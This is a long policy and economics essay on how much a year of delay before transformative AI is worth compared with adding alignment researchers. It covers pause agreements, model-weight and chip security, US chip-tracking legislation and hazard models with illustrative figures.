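Of the model's assumptions, negotiators could do most about growth in computing power. Gan takes this growth as given, but in his model catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows. An agreement that capped the number of chips, or kept nearly all new ones in monitored facilities as the MIRI draft would, could slow the growth of that capacity. Better algorithms would still make a secret programme faster, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

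Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's examples. In Gan's version with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, cooperation lasts 19.1 months, or 27.8 months with matched safety research. The comparison is loose because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's begins when AI matches top experts. Still, Plan A would probably need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or firm control over chips.

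### Time before an agreement and time under one

An extra year can help countries reach an agreement. Verification researchers can test their methods, officials can get to know their counterparts, and an incident may persuade both governments that they face the same danger. The year can also make agreement harder if chips and efficient algorithms spread, or if a stronger China asks for better terms. Inspectors would have fewer chips to track if the delay came from a chip shortage than if companies kept buying chips but trained more slowly.

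A year under an agreement is valuable mainly for safety research, and the gain could be large. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month pause is still 79%. The response window also shrinks during a pause, so the agreement gets harder to keep after its first year. Negotiators can plan for this by tightening inspections over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

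Anyone estimating what an extra year is worth therefore has to specify when it comes. If an agreement to pause delays transformative AI, the extra year can't also count as time to negotiate that agreement. It gives both countries another year of safety research, which the N/T formula already includes, and another year in which either might cheat.

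## Security of chips, data centres and model weights

A rival that can't overtake a paused leader through its own research can try to steal the leader's work. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Spies may also want the algorithms that make training cheaper or models better. Smugglers want chips, which governments would have to track under most agreements to limit AI.

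### How theft shortens a lead

IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities and has about ten times as much computing power for AI. With that lead, American companies could spend up to eight months on safety without falling behind. But if a rival stole a model that the leading company had finished two months earlier, the lead would shrink to two months. It may grow again, since the thief would still have fewer chips, but perhaps not if the stolen model can do AI research by itself. IFP expects foreign governments to make stealing such a model a priority.

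Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

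Slowing AI development can make the theft of model weights more damaging. A stolen model is normally soon out of date, but during a pause it remains among the best in the world. Thieves also have more time to steal one. If they had a 5% chance of success each month (an invented figure), their chance of succeeding at least once would be 46% over a one-year pause and 71% over two years. If better security cut the monthly chance to 1%, those figures would fall to 11% and 21%. A year spent improving security before a pause could therefore make the pause much more useful.

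### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, records of who has used sensitive files |
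| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

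Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware makes model weights slow to steal because they are large. If a model takes up a terabyte and the hardware allows only a gigabyte out a day, copying it would take 1,000 days. Such a limit would be very inconvenient for anyone serving millions of customers from the same machines, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies could use one without seriously harming legitimate work.

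They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Algorithms are harder to protect than weights because an employee may be able to explain an important training method from memory, but can't memorise a terabyte of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge could reach a rival. Experts consulted for the paper thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit people's mistakes and loose talk. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level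 of performance about every eight months, so stealing them could save a rival years of work.

The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels of security, companies might have to restrict researchers' travel and conversations. That would presumably slow alignment research too, since researchers couldn't freely compare results with colleagues elsewhere. If an estimate of the value of an extra year includes the security gained, it should also subtract the research lost to secrecy.

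### What level developers have reached

Developers don't usually publish their security level, so most judgements of it come from outsiders. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI in May 2025, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. In 2026 IFP judged that companies still couldn't stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing weights, which suggests they hadn't reached SL4.

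RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from leading AI companies. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The forum post estimates that the research and development could take five years.

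SL5 is mainly meant for companies that are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the default path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. If they automated it in 2028 and had SL5 ready in 2029, delaying automation by a year would close the gap. If SL5 took until 2031, the same delay would leave a two-year gap.

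A more limited version of SL5 may be available sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre that would run finished models and could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It argues that companies or governments can build one now with proven technology. The centre would have limited outside connections, fixed software and strict limits on entry. These restrictions might suit a government running a sensitive model, but not a company that changes its software every day while training its next one. Such a centre could protect a dangerous model once it was finished, but the model could still be stolen during training.

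### Hardware that helps inspectors

Protected hardware can also help countries verify limits on AI without showing inspectors all their secrets.

A location check can show whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims. A computer at a known place sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check can reveal smuggling but not what the chip is computing.

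In attestation, a chip signs a statement about the code it is running, and an inspector compares the statement with a list of permitted code. IFP hopes future chips will be able to prove facts about how their owners use them without revealing the data.

Both methods fail if the owner can extract the key or alter the chip, so the hardware also needs tamper protection, or at least seals that show when somebody has opened it. Today's chips are weak in this respect. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chipmakers don't promise security against physical attacks, and that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor in the same computer. A cloud company that trusts its own staff may accept this, but an inspector enforcing an international agreement can't, because the party suspected of cheating has the chip in its own building.

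Other methods need no new chips. A meter attached to a data centre's existing equipment could record its power use and help distinguish training from other work. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations to check that the results match. A trusted AI system could read the secret data, report only whether the country had broken the agreement, and erase its memory. IFP notes that none of these methods is mature, but meters and reruns could cover old chips as well as new ones, which would matter a great deal if time were short.

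### US chip-security legislation

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies smuggling advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the bill as requiring location verification, but ZDNet Korea says the committee's version doesn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off.

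Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year. This could be a location signal, an on-site audit or another method. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that audits need only be "periodic". If the owner knows when inspectors are coming, it can move any smuggled chips before they arrive.

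The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had told Representative Bill Foster that chip tracking was feasible. Foster, who cosponsors the bill, had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

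Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The bill wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed the package every year for half a century. If the bill becomes law that month with its one-year deadline intact, the requirement will apply by December 2027, 31 months after lawmakers introduced the bill, with 19 of those months spent on bargaining.

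Months after the trade association expressed its doubts, Nvidia announced, without waiting for the law, that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The prospect of a law and the senators' questioning of Nvidia's chief executive may have done more for chip tracking than another year of engineering would have.

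Congressional leaders attached two related bills to the package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict exports of the machines that make chips. IFP thinks tighter controls like these could raise the US advantage in computing power from 10 times to well over 100 times and add several months to the US lead. It also cites an industry estimate that the lead would grow by about seven months if companies stopped Chinese developers from training on the output of American models. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

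The US Senate has also passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10–30% of the resulting fines. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of the bill's sponsor cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. The bill still needs House approval.

### How fast protected chips replace old ones

A law or agreement that requires new security features in chips does nothing at first about the chips already in use. Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has the features, that the total computing power in use grows by a factor *g* each year, and that owners retire nothing. After *k* years the total is *g^k* times what it was, while the unprotected part hasn't changed. So

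protected share = 1 − 1/*g^k*.

| Growth in computing power per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| *g* = 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| *g* = 4 | 75% | 94% | 98% |

The middle row is an illustrative assumption. The faster growth in the last row comes from Gan's six-month doubling time, which isn't a measurement of the installed stock either. Growth could be slower if the power supply doesn't keep up. IFP cites a projection that data centres of all kinds will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024.

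How much a year of delay adds depends on when the protected chips start to ship. Suppose they start to ship three years from now and *g* is 2.5.

| Transformative AI would otherwise arrive in | Protected share at arrival | With a year of delay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 2.5 years | 0% | 37% | 37 points |
| 3 years | 0% | 60% | 60 points |
| 4 years | 60% | 84% | 24 points |
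| 5 years | 84% | 94% | 10 points |

These gains assume that companies keep buying chips as fast as before. If governments cause the delay by limiting chip production, replacement slows. In the four-year case, the share would reach only 73% if computing power grew by a factor of 1.5 in the extra year, and it would stay at 60% if nobody made new chips. A limit imposed before the protected chips were ready would instead reduce the number of unprotected chips that companies install.

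### Old chips, better attackers and low priority

A protected share of 84% still leaves every old chip in use. If the world had ten million unprotected chips when protected chips began to ship, it would still have ten million two years later. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, those chips could by then train a model that would have needed eight times as many chips two years earlier.

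As the old chips' share shrinks, they become less likely to let a secret programme overtake the rest of the world. But they become a greater threat every year if the aim is to keep a fixed capability out of reach, which Toner expects to get harder as costs fall. For that aim, inspectors would have to find the chips or pay owners to hand them over.

Retiring old chips helps a little. If each year owners scrapped a quarter of their old chips and total computing power still grew by a factor of 2.5, the protected share would be 70% after one year and 91% after two. But owners may sell old chips instead, perhaps to buyers who are harder for inspectors to watch. Software can help more if it works on chips already installed, as location tracking might, but a determined owner can tamper with it more easily than with a feature built into the chip.

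Attackers also gain from an extra year. IFP reports that AI's hacking abilities are doubling about every five months, which would mean a more than fivefold increase in a year. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a system can stop, so a company could fall from SL3 to SL2 without removing any protections. Defenders can use the same AI, as Mozilla did. Physical separation probably loses its value more slowly than software defences, because a hacker can't send commands to a machine with no outside connection. Spies can still recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery.

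Companies often leave available protections unused, which is an even stronger objection to counting on time. IFP's proposal for a two- to three-year national "sprint" towards SL5 gives two reasons. A company bears only part of the harm when a foreign government steals its model, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone accepts slow, inconvenient security. When the proposal appeared, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 wouldn't reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee.

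The first steps wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. IFP cites RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a small secure centre to run models, and $277–345 million for a larger one. Full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. Low priority therefore seems to hold back a pilot more than lack of money or time. An agreement between companies to slow down could help by reducing the competitive disadvantage of accepting inconvenient security, whereas a chip shortage might leave them competing as hard as ever.

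Companies can also use an extra year to build more data centres that are insecure. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to add later, and that some features can't be added later. US government guidance was still unfinished in July 2026, when Guo and Tomlinson published a draft for comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Any centre that companies finish before adopting a suitable standard may need expensive changes.

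### Steps that extra staff can't shorten

More people could speed up some of this work, such as searching software for flaws, attacking prototypes to find weaknesses and writing standards. Other steps take a minimum amount of time that hiring can barely reduce.

| Step | Estimated time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | up to 1 year after the law passes | More staff at the Commerce Department, or a mechanism companies already use |
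| Develop the technology for SL5 | 2–3 years (IFP's sprint) to 5 years (the forum post) | More researchers, but only until they have to wait for hardware |
| Add security features to a new chip | years (Thiergart and colleagues) | An early agreement with the chipmaker |
| Switch to SL5 after full preparation | 6 months (the task force's goal) | Practice |
| Build a new power line for a data centre | about 10 years on average in the US (IFP) | Faster permits, or a site that already has power |
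| Replace unprotected chips | 2 years to reach 84%, if *g* = 2.5 | Faster production, or buying back old chips |

Chip design is probably the clearest case of security work that needs time. As with other inspection devices, nobody can try to defeat a chip until it exists, and a serious hardware flaw may force the chipmaker to repeat much of the process. A second team can work on another design at the same time, but that doesn't make the first chip ready to test any sooner.

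Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise AI companies to approach chipmakers while the basic design is still open. A company that misses that stage may have to wait for the next generation of chips, however many security engineers it hires. If transformative AI were delayed by a year, that generation could come into use first, but it would include the security features only if someone had asked for them in time.

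## How models can include the other gains

The N/T formula doesn't count secure chips or the other non-research gains in the value of a year. A model can include them if it measures both research and these gains by how much risk they remove. A good starting point is a model that already measures research this way but omits the other gains.

### A model with research alone

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models the months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (Gan's model of agreements between countries is in a separate paper.) At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The hazard in any month is the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI that month, given that they haven't already. A pause in development removes the part of the hazard that comes from moving to a stronger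 model, but not the part that comes from running the current one.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both parts:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−*S*).

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. The monthly hazards add up to *H*, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*). The scenario's 75% chance at full speed corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

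In the scenario, *S* grows by 0.086 a month while the company uses its usual 5% of computing power for safety, so each month of research removes about 8% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause at the start adds 1.033 to *S*, which cuts later hazard by 64%, from 1.386 to 0.493. The model in use during the pause adds 0.018 of hazard, bringing the total to 0.511, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The pause costs little because the first model in the scenario is fairly harmless. Gan works out the value of one more month of pause as

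growth in *S* × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks as development goes on and turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and little future hazard is left to reduce.

A later pause can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. In one version, research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and knowledge from the start loses half its value. The company also moves computing power from capability research to safety during the pause. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, which reduces the risk to 27%, while a pause at the start reduces it to 30%.

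Gan presents these figures as a scenario rather than as estimates. He notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5–10%, far below 75%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and research were just as productive, the 12-month pause would cut it to a little under 4%.

### A second stock

Non-research gains can enter the same equation as a second stock, *G*:

hazard = hazard without protection × e^(−*S* − *G*).

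If *G* grows by 0.02 a month (a number chosen for illustration), each month of better oversight, security and preparation removes about 2% of the remaining hazard. After a 12-month pause, *G* has grown by 0.24 and the risk is about 33% instead of 40%.

The 75% has to stay fixed in this calculation. Even at full speed, governments and companies would make some preparations during the 18 months, and a risk estimate for that path should already account for them. So *G* covers only what the extra 12 months add.

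### How much of the fall is due to research

The 33% may still count some gains twice. The 75% and the 40% come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". The 40% is a guess about what would happen under a whole system of regulation, in which outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk.

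A company might stay under such a cap by choosing a less efficient but safer design, spending more on monitoring its models, or deciding in advance who has the authority to switch one off. The AI Futures Project also expects the slower pace to leave time for improving institutions and for society to react.

Gan models this system as a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research, and he calls this a modelling assumption. He then sets the growth of *S* so that the pause lowers the risk to 40%. This attributes the whole reduction to research, including any part due to the assessors, the monitoring and the better institutions.

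If other gains supplied 0.020 of the 0.086, research supplied only 0.066. The pause still ends at 40%, so the year is worth as much as before. But each researcher is worth less, so matching the year takes about 1.3 times as many (0.086/0.066). For a field of 1,000 researchers with five years left, the exchange rate rises from 200 to 260 researchers.

| Assumption | Research, per month | Other gains, per month | Risk after the pause | Researchers per year of delay |
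|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.086 | 0 | 40% | 200 |
| Other gains added on top | 0.086 | 0.020 | 33% | 246 |
| Other gains split off from research | 0.066 | 0.020 | 40% | 260 |

The last column ignores the costs of waiting. Splitting the total raises the exchange rate more than adding to it does, even though the year removes less risk in that case. An evaluator who has only a judgment about the whole year can't tell which row applies.

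The split also affects how fast a crash programme could work. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a limit of 12 months on any delay. To keep the final model under his ceiling, total protection has to reach about 4.05. Because returns diminish, moving every chip to safety research would make the company learn only 2.74 times as fast, and reaching 4.05 would take at least 17.2 months. After the split, the extra chips speed up only the research part, since a company's extra computing power for experiments doesn't help a regulator hire inspectors faster. The minimum therefore rises to about 20 months.

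### The extended exchange rate

Call the protection that the whole field of alignment researchers adds in a year *R*, the protection from other gains in that year *O*, and the costs of waiting *C*, all in the same unit. A year of delay is worth *R* + *O* − *C*. One of the *N* researchers adds *R*/*N* a year, so an extra researcher who works for all *T* remaining years adds *R* × *T*/*N*. If *k* extra researchers match the year, *k* × *R* × *T*/*N* = *R* + *O* − *C*, which gives

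exchange rate = *N*/*T* × (*R* + *O* − *C*) / *R*.

If the model includes only research, *O* and *C* are zero, *R* cancels, and the formula is *N*/*T* again. An evaluator can therefore use the simple formula without knowing how useful alignment research is. When the model also includes the other gains and the costs, *R* cancels only if those gains equal the costs.

| Research gain in a year (*R*) | Researchers per year of delay if other gains exceed costs by 0.20 | Researchers per year of delay if costs exceed other gains by 0.10 |
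|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 250 | 175 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4,200 | none: the year does net harm |

So if other gains exceed the costs, a year is worth a larger number of added researchers when research is less productive. The exchange rate rises because the value of an added researcher falls even faster than the value of the year, which drops from 1.00 in the first row of the middle column to 0.21 in the last. A very high rate may just mean that recruiting researchers is a poor way to reduce risk, so it isn't necessarily good news for delay.

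If the losses from delay exceed its gains outside alignment research, a year of delay is worth fewer researchers when alignment research is less productive. Someone pessimistic about alignment research therefore has a reason to favour delay only if those other gains exceed the losses.

In Gan's 12-month pause, the hazard from the model already in use cancels about 0.035 of the protection gained, which would lower the exchange rate after the split from 260 to 252. Customers also lose services. At the productivity Gan assumes, any policy of this kind that fulfils both of the regulator's promises gives up at least 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. He reports this loss alongside the risk but doesn't convert one into the other. Including lost services in *C* requires that conversion, and people will disagree about it.

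### Substitutes, complements and weakest links

In the expression e^(−*S* − *G*), research and other gains are substitutes, so more of one reduces the need for the other. With enough research, the hazard would approach zero even if no regulator existed. Research and governance may instead be complements, where more of one makes the other more useful. For example, a safety measure may protect people only if developers use it.

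Suppose 1,000 researchers would bring research to a score of 50 in five years, while governance would reach 20. A sixth year would raise both scores by a fifth, to 60 and 24. One extra researcher over the five years would add 0.05 to the research score.

If protection is the sum of the scores, the year adds 14 points, the same gain as from 280 researchers. If protection is the product, the year raises it from 1,000 to 1,440. With governance still at 20, matching that would take 440 researchers, enough to raise the research score to 72. If protection is only as good as the lower score, the year raises it from 20 to 24, and adding researchers can't raise it at all because governance is the lower score.

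Many cases lie between these. Economists often describe them with the formula

protection = (½ × research^ρ + ½ × governance^ρ)^(1/ρ),

in which ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the average, which ranks outcomes just as the sum does. As ρ approaches 0 it behaves like the product, and for very negative values it approaches the lower score.

| How easily research replaces governance | Researchers per year if research is 50 and governance 20 | Researchers per year if research is 20 and governance 50 |
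|---|---|---|
| Fully (sum, ρ = 1) | 280 | 700 |
| Fairly well (ρ = 0.3) | 370 | 504 |
| Partly (product, ρ near 0) | 440 | 440 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1,400 | 304 |
| Very poorly (ρ = −2) | no number is enough | 245 |
| Not at all (lower score) | no number is enough | 200 |

In the right-hand column research is the bottleneck, and the lower-score form again gives *N*/*T*. This equation expresses the case for counting only research. Someone who thinks governance is the bottleneck can swap the scores and conclude that researchers can't replace a year at all. The two sides disagree about which input is scarcer and how well one can substitute for the other, and a better estimate of how much governance improves in a year won't settle that.

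At ρ = −2, more research still helps a little, but even unlimited research would raise protection by less than the extra year does, because governance limits the gain.

Models of how to spend money on AI safety have used a formula of this kind, with research as one input and influence over AI developers as the other. A funder who thinks that one can easily replace the other will buy whichever is cheaper, while a funder who doesn't has to buy the scarcer one even at a high price. Such models can also let research and influence lose value over time. If influence lost a quarter of its value every year, because new companies overtake the ones that a funder knows, only 24% of today's influence would remain after five years, compared with 86% of today's research if research lost 3% a year. The gains from delay can fade too, so *O* should include only what will remain when transformative AI arrives.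 A year added just before then may add more to *O* than a year added now.

More effort may also speed up only part of research. In Gan's scenario, half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. If adding researchers had the same effect, which is not part of the model, a field of 1,000 researchers with five years left would need 960 more to match the gain from one extra year. If all progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, it would need 440 more.

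A fixed lead time has the same effect as a weakest link, because extra alignment researchers can't bring a new chip or law into use any sooner, though people with other skills sometimes can. The claim that no number of researchers can replace a year is therefore only about alignment researchers, and an evaluator should check whether other workers could save that time.

### Writing growth into the model

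So far *O* has been one number, but how much other gains grow in an extra year depends on how the delay comes about. For a year of delay, *O* can be written as

*O* = calendar growth + growth per unit of use × use + expected number of extra incidents × growth per incident.

Suppose that calendar-driven growth contributes 0.08, a normal year of using AI contributes 0.10, and a serious visible failure would contribute 0.20 and has a 30% chance of happening. The total is 0.24, the same as 0.02 a month. With a research gain of 0.793, which is what 0.066 a month comes to, the exchange rate varies with the kind of delay:

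| What happens in the extra year | Calendar | Use | Incidents | *O* | Researchers per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies train more slowly and keep selling existing models | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 260 |
| The same, but with enough care to prevent serious failures | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 | 245 |
| Companies hold back releases, use teaches half as much, and failures stay hidden | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 | 233 |
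| A serious failure happens in public | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 296 |

All the numbers are invented, and the last column leaves out costs. The last row needs the most care. The damage from the failure belongs in *C* and could easily exceed the 0.20. If the delay only postpones a failure that would have happened anyway, the number of extra incidents is zero.

Growth over calendar time is uneven too, because a law brings no benefit until it takes effect. When that date is uncertain, the expected gain from an extra year is the law's benefit multiplied by the chance that it takes effect during that year.

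### When the gain is information

An extra year can also be useful without making AI safer, if people learn during that year whether AI is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have switched by then won't be able to switch back.

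In their example, there is a 20% chance that the harm is real. If it is, it appears after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are stuck with it. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news. If μ is the chance that the technology is harmful and λ is the yearly rate at which real harm would appear, μ falls at the rate

λ × μ × (1 − μ).

With λ at 0.05, one quiet year lowers the 20% to 19.2%, and 20 quiet years lower it to about 8%. The best policy in the example is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

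If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable but still calls for slower adoption, partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a short delay forgoes a smaller share of it. If the damages are small, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on the assumptions and should be interpreted cautiously.

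In this model, people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that this simplification is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave learning through use for later work.

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, the chance of noticing a real harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. If people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the harm is real, adopting half the uses and seeing no harm lowers their estimate to 11%. If they adopt nothing, it stays at 20% however long they wait.

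The case for delay depends on whether people can undo adoption. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful AI does damage of 4, that the chance of harm is 30%, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Adopting everywhere at once has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can withdraw it, they keep it only in the 70% of cases in which it is harmless, so the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.63. The total is 0.43, so immediate adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. If they can't withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.9 × −0.2, or −0.18, and the total is −0.38.

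Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and societies can reverse at least some of what leads to those. People can't test for a permanent loss of control by letting it happen, so they would have to learn from smaller failures or weaker systems. It is uncertain how much they could learn about stronger systems this way.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Using the technology is risky because it can't be undone, and waiting makes people worse off because they are impatient. In this model, a speed limit that adapts as people learn still works whichever way firms learn. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because people have learned a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers from continued scaling.

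Information belongs in *O* only if somebody would act on it. If companies would deploy transformative AI regardless of what people learned in the extra year, revising an estimate from 20% to 19.2%, or even to 90%, would change nothing. An evaluator who adds a term for learning also needs to estimate the chance that a government or company would change its plans in response.

### Estimating the terms

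Nobody has measured *O* for a year of delay. One way to approach it is an inventory of lead times, which lists the measures under way, when each is likely to start working, and how much hazard it would remove. Suppose that the list has three entries:

| Measure | Chance that it starts working in the extra year | Share of remaining hazard it would remove | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of leading models | 40% | 10% | 0.042 |
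| Protected chips in most data centres | 25% | 20% | 0.056 |
| An incident channel with agreed alert thresholds | 50% | 2% | 0.010 |

The last column multiplies the chance by −ln(1 − share), which converts a share of hazard into the unit of *S*. The total is 0.108, and with a research gain of 0.793 the exchange rate is about 227. Bills, standards and construction schedules give some evidence for the second column. The third column is guesswork, although it affects the total as much as the second does.

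An inventory of gains favours those that can be named and dated. It would miss officials getting better at their jobs, or the public becoming harder to mislead. It can also miss what institutions learn from a trial run. Members of the AI Futures Project team disagree about whether to slow AI sharply now, but they all want to try a moderate slowdown immediately so that institutions learn how to manage a stricter one.

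An evaluator could get a second estimate by asking forecasters for the risk of catastrophe under four conditions: (1) transformative AI arrives on the expected date; (2) it arrives on that date, but with an extra year of alignment research already done; (3) it arrives a year later, with an extra year of other preparations but no extra alignment research; and (4) it arrives a year later, with an extra year of both. Answers consistent with the split between 0.066 and 0.020 would be about 75%, 48%, 67% and 40%. A forecaster who gave the first three answers but put the last at 25% would be treating research and other gains as complements.

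Asking separately has an advantage over Gan's method, which has to divide up a single judgment about a whole regulatory system. But the two middle questions describe worlds that can't occur, and people may give unreliable answers to them. No one can check which forecasters are good at this either, because at most one of the four conditions will occur and a catastrophe happens once or not at all. Forecasts of nearer steps are easier to score. An evaluator could ask how many models CAISI will test in 2028 with and without $100 million a year from Congress, then check the forecast for whichever case occurs. That would improve the second column of the inventory, but not the third.

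Double counting is the most likely error here, because the same improvement can appear under several headings. A chip that proves its location helps to stop smuggling, makes an agreement easier to verify and gives a regulator better information. If the chip is valuable mainly because it makes an agreement possible, listing 10% for the chip and another 10% for the agreement counts much of the benefit twice. Tests for dangerous behaviour, which are partly alignment research, can likewise be counted in both *R* and *O*.

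An evaluator can check for overlap by removing one entry from the inventory and estimating how much protection the others would still provide. If removing the chip also removes most of the agreement's value, the two should share one entry. A forecast of the risk after a full year of delay already includes every item the forecaster had in mind. The evaluator can use the inventory to divide that forecast between research and other gains, or as a separate estimate to compare with it. Adding the inventory to the forecast would count those items twice, which is the mistake that turned 40% into 33%.

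## When including the other gains changes the conclusion

A corrected exchange rate is useful only if it changes someone's decision. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and transformative AI is six years away. A proposed programme would bring transformative AI's arrival forward by a year, for example by making AI models more reliable and so more profitable, but would also add 220 alignment researchers immediately.

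The field produces 6,000 researcher-years without the programme (1,000 researchers × 6 years) and 6,100 with it (1,220 × 5). The programme is worthwhile because it adds 220 researchers, and only 200 are needed to make up for the lost year (1,000 researcher-years ÷ 5 years).

The lost year would also have brought better oversight, more secure chips and other gains, along with some drawbacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for each unit of protection from research, these gains would have been worth 0.5 units and the drawbacks would have subtracted 0.3. The extended formula then gives a rate of 200 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.3), or 240 researchers, so the programme is no longer worthwhile.

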